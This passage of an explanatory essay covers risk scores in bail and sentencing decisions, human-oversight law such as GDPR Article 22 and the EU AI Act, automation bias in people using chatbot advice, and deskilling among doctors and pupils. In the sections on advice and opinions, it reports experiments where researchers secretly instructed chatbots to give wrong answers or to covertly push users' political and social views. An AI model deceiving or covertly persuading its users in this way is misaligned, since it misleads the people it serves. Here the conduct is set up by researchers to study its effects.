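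The clearest evidence comes from defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had no risk factors. A judge learns almost nothing from hearing that such a person is low risk, but the share of lenient decisions in these cases still rose from 66 per cent to about 81 per cent.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a judge releases someone who commits a crime, everyone can see her mistake. If she jails someone who would have behaved well, nobody ever finds out. Let *p* be the chance that a defendant misbehaves if she doesn't set money bail, and *M* the cost to her reputation when that happens. Let *q* be the chance that money bail keeps him in jail, and *D* the cost to her of jailing him. She sets money bail when

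*pM* > *qD*.

Suppose *q* is 0.5, *D* is 4 and *M* is 20. The judge sets money bail for anyone with more than a 10 per cent chance of misbehaving. If the recommendation lets her share the blame with the legislature, so that *M* falls to 10, her threshold for setting bail rises to 20 per cent. A defendant with a 15 per cent chance is now released without money bail, although her prediction about him has not changed.

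The results fit this account, but court records don't show what judges were thinking. Some may have accepted the legislature's view that too many people were in jail. Either way, the law changed how judges weighed risk. That isn't obviously bad, since the legislature was elected to make such choices, although the judges were also elected to make them.

### Whom judges overrode

Kentucky judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk", and they often did. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by only four, from 63 to 67 per cent. This looks much smaller than Albright's estimate partly because the two measure different things. Some defendants pay money bail and go home,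 so dropping the bail saves them money without changing whether they are released. The Intercept (2020) cites research by the law professor Megan Stevenson, who found that more than half of the initial gain had disappeared by early 2016.

Overrides also affected Black and white defendants differently. Before the law took effect, judges made lenient decisions for both groups at similar rates, about 30 and 31 per cent. In Albright's 2024 version, the recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Black defendants had somewhat higher scores on average, so they would have been 3.3 points less likely to get a lenient decision even if judges had followed every recommendation. The actual gap was 9.3 points.

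Most of the racial gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often. Little of it arose because individual judges followed the recommendation for white defendants and overrode it for Black ones. When Albright's analysis allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, the gap shrank by three quarters, and what remained could have been due to chance. Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect judges less from blame in racially mixed places. But the pattern was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for which counties were rural, so something else about cities might be responsible.

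Training judges to treat defendants alike within their own courtrooms would have done little to reduce the gap in Kentucky, because it came mainly from differences between courtrooms. Auditing the score wouldn't have revealed the gap, since everyone with the same number of points received the same recommendation.

### How a score changes the weight of risk

Kentucky's recommendation encouraged leniency. A score without a recommendation might have the opposite effect, because it draws attention to the defendant's risk but not to the harm that jail could do him. A judge may learn that a defendant is high risk but have no estimate of how likely he is to lose his flat if she jails him.

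In experiments in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked lay people to predict what defendants would do, with or without a risk score. The scores made predictions more accurate on average, but participants were bad at judging when a score was wrong, and departing from it usually made their predictions worse. Race also influenced how they used the scores.

In 2021, Green and Chen moved from studying predictions to studying decisions. They had 2,140 people decide either whether to release defendants before trial or whether to approve government loans for home improvements, and examined how strongly perceived risk affected those decisions. When shown a risk score, participants in the bail task responded more strongly to increases in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9 per cent. Participants in the loan task became more cautious overall and gave out 8.3 per cent less aid. These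 shifts worked against the benefit of better predictions.

This is the most direct evidence that a score can change someone's judgement while improving her predictions. The participants weren't judges or loan officers, and their decisions were hypothetical, but in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) cites other simulations in which judges and law students also gave risk more weight after seeing a score. He adds that people don't notice themselves doing this, so asking a judge whether the score influenced her may not reveal much.

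Similar concerns arise when other public agencies use scores to predict child maltreatment, long-term unemployment and homelessness. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023), a study of child welfare, argues that scores built from administrative records define risk too narrowly and draw attention away from the complicated circumstances that families and caseworkers face. For instance, a record may show how many times someone has reported a family, but not that a grandmother has just moved in to help.

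Experienced officials may also resist a score because it leaves out some of their aims. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) studied Virginia, which gave judges risk scores to use in sentencing. Judges responded by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but Stevenson and Doleac detected no gain in public safety or fall in incarceration. *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), a Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summary of a lecture by Stevenson, notes that judges were explicitly told the scores were supposed to lower prison numbers. In the abstract of an earlier version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac also report that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

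Part of the explanation is that judges tended to be lenient with young defendants, whose age raises their scores because young people are more likely to reoffend. This leniency was a mistake if the only aim of a sentence is to prevent crime, but courts have long regarded young people as less to blame for what they do. A researcher who counts every such override as an error has assumed that judges shouldn't care about blame. The Virginia judges may have predicted reoffending well but had aims besides preventing it, so the results don't show that they predicted badly.

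### The outcomes nobody sees

It is hard to tell whether decisions based on a risk score are better than a judge's. Researchers can check whether a released defendant came back to court, but they can't know whether a jailed defendant would have. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Researchers can't solve it by studying only released defendants, because the judge may have jailed the others for reasons missing from the records, such as a threat made in the courtroom.

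Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem in 2018 by comparing strict and lenient judges who handled similar cases in New York City. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. Researchers know what happened to all 90 of the lenient judge's defendants. They can have an algorithm choose the ten riskiest to jail, then compare the remaining 80 with the strict judge's 80. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 miss court, the algorithm has chosen better than the strict judge at the same release rate. By this kind of reasoning, Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce the jail population by 42 per cent with no increase in crime.

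That is a very large potential benefit, and anyone who opposes risk scores has to weigh it against the scores' harms. But the estimate is for an algorithm that decides alone. The benefit may be much smaller when judges can override the scores, as it was in Kentucky and Virginia.

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested that arrangement between 2017 and 2019. Researchers randomly selected the cases in which a judge would see the PSA before choosing between cash bail and a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without a deposit. Imai and colleagues, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found that showing the judge the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. They found weaker evidence that it led to harsher decisions for men with high scores and milder ones for women.

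Researchers can't observe what the people given cash bail would have done without it, but random assignment still lets them compare how many mistakes the judge makes with and without the score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later paper on the trial, develops this approach. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, of whom *G* would behave well on a signature bond. Because the assignment is random, *G* should be about the same in both groups. Without the score, the judge gives signature bonds to 700 people, of whom 600 behave well. With it, she gives them to 720, of whom 630 behave well. The number who got cash bail unnecessarily is therefore *G* − 600 without the score and *G* − 630 with it. Nobody knows *G*, but it cancels out when we subtract, so about 30 fewer people got cash bail unnecessarily with the score. Misconduct among people given signature bonds also fell,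 from 100 cases to 90.

Those figures are invented. In the real Dane County study, by Imai and colleagues, the score's recommendations did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and following them automatically would generally have produced worse decisions than the judge made. Kleinberg and colleagues' seemingly contradictory results came from a more sophisticated algorithm in a different city. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that Imai and colleagues studied a single judge, who may have been unusually good or unusually stubborn.

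Another trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, reduces the problem of hidden reasons. Judges there make the first decision from paper files without meeting the defendant. *Triage Score* (2026) explains that researchers could therefore see everything the judge saw. If two defendants have very similar files and the judge releases only one, the released defendant's behaviour is a reasonable guide to what the other would have done if released.

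### Judges without scores

Criticism of risk scores can make unaided judges sound better than they are. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang tested bail decisions in Miami and Philadelphia for racial bias by looking at defendants whom judges only just decided to release. If judges applied the same standard to everyone, Black and white defendants in this group would be equally likely to be rearrested. But in one version of their paper, *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, the white defendants were 19.8 percentage points more likely to be rearrested, which means judges were accepting more risk from white defendants than from Black ones.

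Unaided decisions can also be erratic. *Judging Risk* reports that a federal judge found bail decisions in Harris County, Texas, to be arbitrary in practice, and found that judges there departed from the pretrial department's release recommendations up to 66 per cent of the time. Albright cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's finding that judges become harsher after an unrelated local defendant is arrested for a violent crime. A points system has other faults, but an unrelated arrest does not change the scores it produces.

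Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that when judges overrode an algorithm, about 90 per cent of them did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10 per cent did better. They seemed to use relevant information the algorithm didn't have, and they reacted less to dramatic events.

This result suggests that the value of human oversight depends on who provides it. A human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or can override what a machine proposes, improved decisions when that person was one of the good judges and otherwise usually made them worse. A court could in principle give more discretion to the judges with the best records, but those records measure how well judges predict misconduct. A judge who released young defendants because she thought them less to blame would score badly, even if her reasons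 were good.

### When a score counts as the decision

With several exceptions, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Green points out that this right doesn't cover most of the controversial government uses of algorithms, because a person already makes the final decision. The rule may also encourage agencies to avoid it by having someone approve whatever the computer proposes. European data protection authorities have said that a token gesture doesn't count as human involvement.

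The EU Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that produces credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, the company refused to give details and said that its customers made the decisions. The court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the woman would have no real protection, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender wouldn't know how the score worked.

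The ruling's test is how much a score influences the outcome, rather than who signs the letter. This is an improvement for borrowers whose bank turns down nearly everyone below a certain score. It also means the same score could count as a decision at one bank but not at another. The test may also miss the influence Green and Chen found. An official who often overrides the scores doesn't appear to draw strongly on them, but seeing them every day may still have made her more cautious about everyone.

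American courts have relied on the judge's discretion as a safeguard when using risk scores. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial risk score, as long as they used it to inform a sentence and not to determine it. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no point in using one that may never do so. The criticism is slightly unfair, since a court can find that a score made no difference in one case without requiring that it never make any. But Green is right that the judge's discretion doesn't resolve the court's own concerns about the score's accuracy.

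The EU's AI Act goes further than Article 22 of the GDPR for systems it classes as high-risk, which include credit scoring and several uses in policing and the courts. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override or stop them, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

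As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, delayed it partly because technical standards weren't ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists by area, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws. Systems in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their designs change significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

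### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world that call for human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines the word precisely, but together they suggest that a reviewer must be free to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider other evidence.

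Green argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require. When officials are free to disagree, they tend to override good advice. Explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. He cites police in London, who judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Green thinks the task is inherently difficult, since an agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to catch its mistakes.

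He also argues that oversight policies do harm because they reassure the public and shift blame onto junior employees. After facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he himself had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The detectives should have checked the match, but they hadn't chosen to buy the system.

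Some of Green's evidence is less one-sided than his conclusion. He acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. The best judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study improved on the algorithm. Many of the experiments he cites used lay people, who had no professional knowledge to add.

He proposes moving the main check from the individual official to the institution. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is appropriate, and show evidence that staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public would then review this justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without the public's approval. If an algorithm violates people's rights or isn't trustworthy, adding a human reviewer wouldn't make it acceptable.

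This would have exposed the weak results in Virginia and Dane County before other places copied them, provided someone ran the trials. But it requires evidence only for the algorithm. If an agency can't produce enough, its officials keep making decisions without the algorithm, and nobody requires them to show that they are accurate or fair. A stronger version would compare decisions made with and without the algorithm by the same standard, including how each approach treats different groups.

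Public review is better suited to questions of judgement than to questions of accuracy. Citizens can't easily tell whether a score predicts missed court dates, but they can reasonably debate how many people to jail to prevent one missed date. Kentucky's legislature settled that question openly when it set the cutoff at 14 points. Judges then overrode the algorithm's recommendation in many cases, so a public decision about it wouldn't determine what happened to each defendant.

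## How AI advice changes reasoning while it is being used

Kentucky's judges often overrode a computer's advice, but people can also follow such advice too readily. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied this problem in aircraft cockpits, where pilots increasingly relied on automatic warnings. They called it automation bias, and it also includes assuming that nothing is wrong because a machine has given no warning.

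Suppose a warning light comes on in a cockpit, indicating that the left engine is on fire, although the engine's temperature gauge looks normal. If the pilot shuts the engine down without checking the gauge, she makes an error of commission, because she acts on bad advice. If the engine is overheating but she doesn't check the gauge because the light is off, she makes an error of omission. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to list the risks in a contract can make either error, by fighting over a harmless clause that the chatbot flagged or overlooking a dangerous one that it left out. Recent experiments with chatbots mostly test errors of commission, since researchers can simply give people a wrong answer and count how many accept it.

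People also reject good advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) cites research in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, although averaging the two opinions would have made them more accurate. The radiologists who gave CheXpert's predictions too little weight made a similar mistake. Discouraging people from relying on AI can therefore worsen some of their decisions.

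### A test with a tempting wrong answer

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied how people reason when they can ask a chatbot for the answer. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants in total and were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their predictions and planned analyses in advance.

Each participant answered seven questions that invite a wrong first answer. A question of this kind might say that a kettle and a mug cost £44 together, and that the kettle costs £40 more than the mug, then ask for the price of the mug. Many people immediately think of £4. But then the kettle would cost £44 and the two together £48. If the mug costs *m*, the kettle costs *m* + 40, so

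*m* + (*m* + 40) = 44.

That makes 2*m* equal to 4, and the mug costs £2.

Participants with an assistant could consult ChatGPT inside the survey as much as they liked and enter any answer they chose. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the correct answer to about half the questions, picked at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, with a short explanation each time. For the kettle question, its wrong answer might have been that the mug costs £4 because 44 minus 40 is 4.

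The table shows the percentage of questions that people answered correctly in the first and third experiments.

| Experiment | No assistant | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third, without rewards or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, with rewards and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, people opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they adopted its answer 93 per cent of the time if it was right and 80 per cent of the time if it was wrong, so they noticed few of the errors. The wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points across all questions, including those for which people never opened the chat. If an unopened chat made no difference, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the questions for which people did open it.

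Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool, such as a calculator, but keeps reasoning about the problem.

Having the assistant also made people more confident in their answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, their confidence averaged 77, compared with 65 for people without it. Confidence didn't fall significantly among people who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant.

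In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each question. Without the assistant, the time limit cut accuracy from 47 to 33 per cent. Among people who consulted the assistant at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 80 to 71 per cent when the assistant was right, and from 20 to 12 per cent when it was wrong. A correct assistant therefore helped people more when their time was limited, but they didn't consult it any more often than people with unlimited time.

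The third experiment offered some participants 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and told them after every question whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42 per cent of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for the others. But rewards and feedback also helped them a great deal on the question they answered unaided, so they still scored about 19 points lower when the assistant was wrong than when they worked alone. The drop was 12 points for participants without rewards. The comparison is rough because each person answered only one question unaided, but it suggests that a wrong assistant lowered scores more among people who were trying harder.

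### Whether following the assistant was a mistake

Most ChatGPT users have found that it usually gets simple arithmetic right, and the participants didn't know that Shaw and Nave had tampered with it, so trusting it may have been sensible. Shaw and Nave themselves say that surrender isn't inherently irrational and deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy.

Their own figures support this more than the word "surrender" suggests. Let *r* be the share of questions that the assistant gets right. Using the results of the first experiment, a person with access to it can expect to answer

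71.0*r* + 31.5(1 − *r*) = 31.5 + 39.5*r*

per cent correctly. That is more than the unaided 45.8 per cent whenever *r* is above about 0.36. Even with an assistant that was wrong half the time, participants did about five points better than people without one. If it had been right 95 per cent of the time and people had used it in the same way, they would have scored 69 per cent. They would have scored 95 by copying every answer, so with a good assistant their larger mistake would have been consulting it too little.

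But anyone could have checked the price of the mug in a few seconds by adding it to the price of the kettle. Skipping a check that would take an hour is easier to defend.

The design can show that people's accuracy depended heavily on the assistant's, but not how much they thought. When participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they gave its answer 73 per cent of the time across the three experiments, and Shaw and Nave count all these cases as surrender. Some of these people may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing. Others might have given the same answer without help, since the assistant's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to think of first. The count also leaves out anyone who copied a correct answer without reading the question. A better test would be to tell participants how reliable the assistant is and see whether they check a less reliable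 one more often.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can learn an assistant's reliability for themselves. Participants discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with a chatbot. In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable chatbot 67 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 21 per cent. Without that feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 48 per cent.

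So people's trust was sensible only when someone told them how the advice had turned out, because they couldn't judge it from the arguments themselves. In the last conversation of the first experiment, the chatbot was about as successful when it argued for a false answer as when it argued for a true one. The questions were hard and the researchers had instructed the chatbot to be persuasive, so people may do better with ordinary advice on a familiar subject. But people often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and they may wait months to find out whether it was right, or never find out if the advice was about something like a career.

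Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition and slow deliberation, and Shaw and Nave propose adding AI as a third system. No participant in their experiments got advice from a person, so the results don't show that relying on AI differs from relying on a clever colleague. Jones and colleagues compared the two and found that participants followed the chatbot 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent. A good record also increased participants' trust in the chatbot more than their trust in people.

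### Losing the option of not answering

Marcoccia and colleagues ran five experiments, published in July 2026, to test whether AI advice makes people less willing to say they don't know an answer. They asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also ask an AI model.

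The researchers chose details that people seldom describe online, so that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, would nearly always be wrong. Newer models often answered the same questions correctly, though three leading ones all failed to name the vehicle that a character drives in an Italian comedy.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for people who could consult it. In a repeat that showed participants answers the model had already produced, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. In a later experiment that also measured confidence, people without AI answered 28 per cent of the questions correctly and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average, while people with AI answered 10 per cent correctly and rated their confidence at 76.

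Paying for accuracy helped only a little. In three of the experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they should have answered only if they were more than 50 per cent sure. In the experiment that reminded them of this before every question, people without AI declined 41 per cent of questions, got 27 per cent right and 32 per cent wrong, and lost about half a cent per question on average. People with AI declined 8 per cent, got 16 per cent right and lost about 6 cents per question.

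Marcoccia and colleagues argue that answering instead of saying "I don't know" can't have been sensible delegation, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. If they expected the model to be right nine times out of ten, answering was reasonable, and declining would have meant giving up money they could expect to earn. The researchers acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" as much when the advice is usually good.

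The fall in correct answers is harder to excuse, because people who used the model only when they had no idea would have kept the answers they already knew. Since they got fewer right, some of them must have given up an answer they knew, or could have worked out, for the model's wrong one. The model also never answered "I don't know", so participants had no warning that these questions were harder for it than most. If it had sometimes answered that way, participants might have found it easier to do the same.

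### Advice about opinions

Researchers can count mistakes about a kettle or a film, but opinions on public policy can't be marked right or wrong. For those, researchers can only measure whether people's views move towards the position the AI presents.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, while the others had an assistant that suggested how to continue whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue to one group that social media is good and to another that it is bad. The researchers repeated the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, because otherwise the assistant tended to agree with people who had already taken the other side.

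The assistant changed what people wrote, and in a survey afterwards their own opinions had also shifted towards its position. The researchers waited a while after the writing task before asking about opinions, so that participants would be less likely to guess the study's purpose. Even so, someone who has just argued in public that social media is harmful may want to sound consistent, and a survey on the same day can't show how long the change lasts.

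Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues found the same kind of shift in two later experiments with 2,582 people in total (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*). According to Scientific American, most participants didn't think the suggestions were biased or notice that their own views had changed. In the terms used earlier, the assistant only automated some typing, and writers could reject all of its suggestions.

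In a much longer trial, covert persuasion by a chatbot had almost no effect. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of these had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the open conversation.

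The main difference may be how much each person read about the subject. Jakesch and colleagues told everyone to write about social media, and the assistant made suggestions throughout. In the eight-week trial, users chose what to talk about, and most people probably don't often ask a chatbot about economic policy. If so, the effect was small because the subject rarely came up, not because people resisted the chatbot's arguments when it did. That is still reassuring about covert political persuasion, because a company can't easily make its users talk about politics, but it is less reassuring about an assistant that drafts someone's emails on one subject all day.

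Experiments on open persuasion also suggest that the amount of information matters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and championship debaters, largely because it produced more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. A chatbot that slips in an occasional remark lacks most of this advantage.

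People may also defend their opinions less against a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Many people thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. But arguing back also makes people remember their own reasons, which is useful even if the other side never changes its position.

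### What the remedies cost

Warnings did not help in Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments. The researcher Mor Naaman told Scientific American, "We told people before, and after, to be careful," and "nothing helped". Teaching people about AI may work better, at least in politics, where *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some benefit.

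Showing advice only on request also seems to make little difference. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments without rewards, people declined to answer 2 per cent of the time when they had to click to see the AI's answer and 1 per cent when it appeared automatically. Those who had to click did so for about five of the six questions.

Rewards and feedback have a larger effect. Together they doubled the rate at which Shaw and Nave's participants rejected wrong answers, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that people made fewer errors of commission when they were accountable for their accuracy. But feedback requires somebody to know the right answer soon afterwards. A hospital might manage this by mixing old scans with known diagnoses into a radiologist's work,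 but reading them would take time away from current patients.

A different approach is to make people answer before they see the advice. They then have to form their own view, and may be more reluctant to give it up. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants decided whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw an answer from an AI that the researchers had deliberately biased. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer only about a third of the time. Shaw and Nave's participants, who could ask before answering, followed a wrong assistant much more often. But the tasks were too different to attribute this gap to the order alone, since people can see for themselves whether a face looks sad.

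Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments all committed to an answer before talking to the chatbot, but this didn't protect them from being persuaded. In the first experiment, the chatbot was wrong four times in a row, and participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. They still switched to its answer on the fifth question 61 per cent of the time. The researchers had picked a question that each person felt unsure about, and estimated that about 40 per cent would have switched by chance. Still, guessing an answer first seems to offer little protection against a fluent argument.

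When answering before seeing an AI's advice makes people hold on to their views, they hold on to wrong ones too. Suppose a person gets half of a set of yes-or-no questions right, then switches her answer on a third of her disagreements with the AI, chosen at random. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time and makes its mistakes independently of hers, she ends up with 63 per cent correct, compared with 90 if she had copied it. If the AI is right only 10 per cent of the time, she gets 37 per cent instead of 10. Her loss with the good AI equals her gain with the bad one, so answering first helps only if the AI is often wrong or she can tell which disagreements to take seriously.

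Working out an answer before seeing the assistant's also uses up time that the assistant was supposed to save. In the kettle and mug example, this takes only a few seconds, but someone who has to write her own ten-page report before seeing the chatbot's may no longer need it.

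## What happens to skill after people rely on the tool

Working out an answer before looking at the machine's takes extra time but provides practice. People who skip that practice may lose an ability or never acquire it, which researchers call deskilling. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why deskilling can matter most when the machine works well.

### Operators who only watch

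*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about the operators of industrial plants. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the rest, which is usually watching the machine and taking over when something goes wrong.

To raise the temperature in a tank, an experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments, and the temperature rises smoothly. A beginner overshoots, corrects too much and overshoots the other way. This kind of timing fades without use, so a veteran who has only watched a screen for years may control the tank like a beginner. When the temperature swings, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he is causing the swings. And he takes over only when something unusual has happened, which is when he needs more skill than average.

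Operators also forget what they know about the plant, because people remember best what they use often. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has to take over suddenly hasn't had that time to prepare. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills their operators had learned under manual control, and that later operators would never have those skills.

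Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge also anticipated Green's objection that staff can't easily catch the mistakes of a system that makes better decisions than they do.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. But a simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get little practice at work.

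The crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots had little recent experience of flying by hand, closely fits Bainbridge's account. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the ironies she described remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Her paper is mainly an argument, though, and doesn't measure how much skill people lose or how quickly. Researchers have since begun to measure this by giving people AI and then taking it away.

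### Doctors looking for polyps

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The tool was then on some days and off others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it once they were used to it.

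Before they had the tool, 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the months after they got it, they found at least one in 22.4 per cent of 648 examinations without the tool and in 25.3 per cent of examinations with it.

Once the doctors had the tool, they did about three percentage points better on days with it than on days without it, but their results with it were no better than before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefits of these tools, because regular use of AI may have made doctors in the comparison groups worse at working without it.

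The study was not an experiment, though, and the two periods differed. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study included almost twice as many examinations from the second period as from the first. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in this study.

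The doctors are more likely to have searched less actively, because they had got used to being prompted, than to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and only three months had passed. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when the AI was on. If the problem is attention, it might recover much faster than a forgotten skill would.

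A Norwegian trial supports this idea. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had a detection tool, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it completely. Experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across in 28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent of examinations in the three stages. For less experienced doctors, the figures were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was significantly better or worse in the last stage than in the first.

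This is only partly reassuring. The tool didn't help the experienced doctors, so they may never have relied on it. The others gained experience during the study, which could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last stage. A hospital that buys such a tool will also probably keep it, so its doctors will be in the same position as the Polish ones, who sometimes had to work without a tool they were used to.

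### Pupils and programmers who don't learn the skill

The Polish doctors already had their skill, but *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied people who were still acquiring one, nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. The experiment ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils first practised maths problems and then took an exam with no help. During practice, some used an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, some used a version whose instructions, based partly on teachers' advice, were meant to protect learning, and the rest had only their notes and textbook.

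Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, but 17 per cent lower in the exam. Pupils with the guarded chatbot scored 127 per cent higher in practice than those without AI, and about the same in the exam. The guarded version therefore prevented the harm, but the gains in practice didn't carry over to the exam.

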